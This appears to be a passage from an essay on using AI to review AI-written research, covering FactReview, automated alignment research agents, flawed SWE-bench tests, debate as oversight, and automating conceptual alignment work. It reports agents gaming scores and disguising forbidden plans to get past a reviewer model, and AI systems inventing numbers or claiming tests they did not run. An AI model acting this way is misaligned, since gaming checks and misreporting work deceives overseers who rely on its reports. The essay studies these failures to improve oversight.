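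Running code explains little of this improvement. In the subset of 28 papers used to test this step, turning it off raised the share of bad claims endorsed from 6.5% to 8.0%. FactReview got at least one experiment to finish for 14 of these papers, but obtained valid evidence about a claim for only eight. Obstacles included missing files, incompatible software versions and crashes. If the whole benefit came from the eight papers with valid evidence, and bad claims were spread evenly among the 28, the reduction in those eight would be about five percentage points, so rerunning experiments may be quite useful when it works.

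Two other parts of the system made a bigger difference. FactReview endorsed 12.7% of bad claims without the check on experimental design, and 12.4% when a model chose the final labels instead of a program with fixed rules, even though the model had the same evidence and rules. BadScientist's reviewers often set aside problems they had already found, and having a program apply fixed rules prevents this.

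In one case, FactReview tested a paper's claim that its system generated 3D city scenes to match a user's written instructions. FactReview ran the system on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and the system passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene. FactReview and Codex both labelled the claim questionable, while the single call to GPT-5.5 had labelled it supported. FactReview also measured an image quality score of about 391, where lower is better, while the paper reported 369.

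FactReview also helped people review papers. Graduate students who used its reports found 9.4 of the known problems per paper in 25 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes when they worked alone. The 25 minutes don't include the time FactReview took to prepare its report. FactReview cost about $14 per paper when an experiment finished.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Jienan Chen, 2026) proposes building review around such checks. Authors would submit working code and a short list of claims, and an AI system run by the conference would repeat the experiments and prepare a report for human reviewers. The paper does not test this design. FactReview's failures suggest that the hard part would be getting other people's code to run, so a conference might have to require code that already works on the conference's machines. Even then, a rerun would not expose invented numbers like Kimi Code's.

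Human experts who check AI reviews may also rely on a model to do it. One of the scientists who rated AI criticisms for Kim and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to verify a claim from Gemini instead of going through the paper's code. Claude's answer was that the claim was correct. That may well have been right, but the rating then reflects agreement between two models rather than an expert's independent finding.

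### Scoring the research by its outcome

In some fields, a reviewer can skip the paper and measure whether the proposed method works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applies this approach to methods that AI agents devised for training undesirable behaviour out of other models. The methods targeted ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to hidden instructions. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and tried them on small open-weight models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

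Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. Closing 60%, 50% and 40% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score 49%, while closing 90%, 60% and 0% would score 0%, although the ordinary average is 50% in both cases. This makes it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

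The researchers hid another benchmark for each behaviour from the agents and used the operating system to block access to it. The agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. This is much better evidence of real improvement than a rising score on the tests the agents were optimising, because overoptimisation would have raised those scores too. When the researchers let agents optimise just one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

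The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a fresh test. They used Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods also reduced nearly all of the behaviours in Petri, including in models up to 4.7 times larger. Some of the evidence still depends on AI judgement, since models grade the Petri conversations and some of the benchmark answers. But they grade what the trained model does, so a well-written paper about the method cannot affect the grades.

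The comparison with human researchers is only limited evidence that the agents' ideas were better. The study recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans submitted 30 ideas in total and could not revise them after seeing results, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each behaviour. If human and AI ideas were equally good and varied at random, the agents would still have the best one on all seven behaviours about 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in far larger numbers than people can, not as a direct comparison.

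Their system also used AI to review AI-written papers. Before each training run, an agent wrote a short paper about its method, without results, and could not change it later. Claude Opus 4.8 read the paper and the code, and blocked the run if the two did not match or the method used forbidden data. The author and the reviewer were the same model, but a favourable review could not raise a method's score.

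After the runs, the researchers used a monitor to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 cases led to a method that the researchers reported. The true number could be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final judgement on each suspected case.

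In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimising for Petri scores, so this result is weaker evidence than those from the hidden benchmarks.

### When the test is wrong

An outside check can itself be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems with automated tests that check models' solutions. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software developers screened the problems for unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if all the others are sound. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so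 a model could pass by recalling a solution instead of working it out.

Few people had cause to suspect the tests while models were failing many problems for other reasons. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining failures comes from bad tests. If a conference rejected every paper that failed an automated check, it could have the same problem. FactReview more cautiously labels a claim questionable rather than flawed if the authors might be able to explain the discrepancy.

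### Two models arguing before a judge

Some claims can't be proved or tested by rerunning an experiment, but they can still be contested. In debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the arguments and chooses between the answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a weak judge could supervise much stronger models.

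In peer review, one model would defend a paper, another would attack it, and a judge would decide between them. For example, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 programs, but a critic with access to the files could point out that they contain evidence for only 20 of those tests. The defender would have to produce evidence for the other 67, and the judge would need to look only at the disputed files.

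In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Model judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% after reading a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%. However, the judges could rely on a small outside check as well as on the arguments, because software marked which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine.

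Later results were more mixed. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and logic. Debate gave better results than having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. It also gave better results than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped only in some cases.

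*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate also helped people judge disputed factual claims. Their accuracy was up to about 10 points higher than when a single AI adviser argued one side.

These results suggest that debate is most useful in peer review when the critic has the code and data and can quote them in a form the judge can verify. Debate helped least reliably when the judge already had all the evidence, as happens in peer review if everyone has only the manuscript. It should still reduce leniency there, because one model is assigned to find faults. But debate cannot supply knowledge that both models lack, so if neither notices that the test data overlap with the training data, the judge won't learn of it from them.

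When an argument has hundreds of plausible steps and a false conclusion, a critic may know that a step is wrong but be unable to say which. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. It could easily happen with a long proof that has no Lean version. A capable critic can also find something to attack in any paper, so the judge still has to decide which faults matter, a task at which experts found AI reviewers weak.

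### Research with no outside check

Some research consists entirely of argument. Conceptual alignment researchers, for example, study what could go wrong with AI systems more capable than any that exist, and whether a proposed safety argument would still hold for them. Nobody can run experiments on such systems yet, and the central terms are often too vague to formalize in Lean.

*Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes conceptual alignment research from empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate much as they do work in other sciences. Carlsmith considers conceptual work harder to automate safely because it is harder to evaluate, but he is cautiously hopeful. He suggests automating empirical work first and using the results, such as better ways to detect errors and dishonesty in models, to make AI help with conceptual work more trustworthy.

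Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving (one of the researchers who first proposed debate) are more sceptical in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that automated research could fail even if no model tries to sabotage it. Alignment involves important tasks with no clear standard of success, and people are poor at supervising many of them. AI researchers could therefore make systematic errors that neither people nor other models notice, and developers would conclude that an unsafe system was safe. They consider this worse than failing to find a solution, because developers who know they have failed can still hold back.

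The disagreement depends largely on whether a reviewer that is reliable on checkable work stays reliable on work that nobody can check. Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the strong models did much worse on one dataset than on the other, and nobody could have told which was harder without the reference labels. In Carlsmith's favour, many conceptual arguments contain parts that a reviewer can test, such as a mathematical step or a prediction about existing models. An AI reviewer that caught errors in those parts would remove some bad arguments, even if it could not confirm the good ones.

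Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded, but this does not settle the disagreement, because people had already decided which ten behaviours to look for and built benchmarks for them. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended work, and that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Deciding which failures still need benchmarks is conceptual work, and an AI reviewer's approval would look the same whether or not the list was complete.
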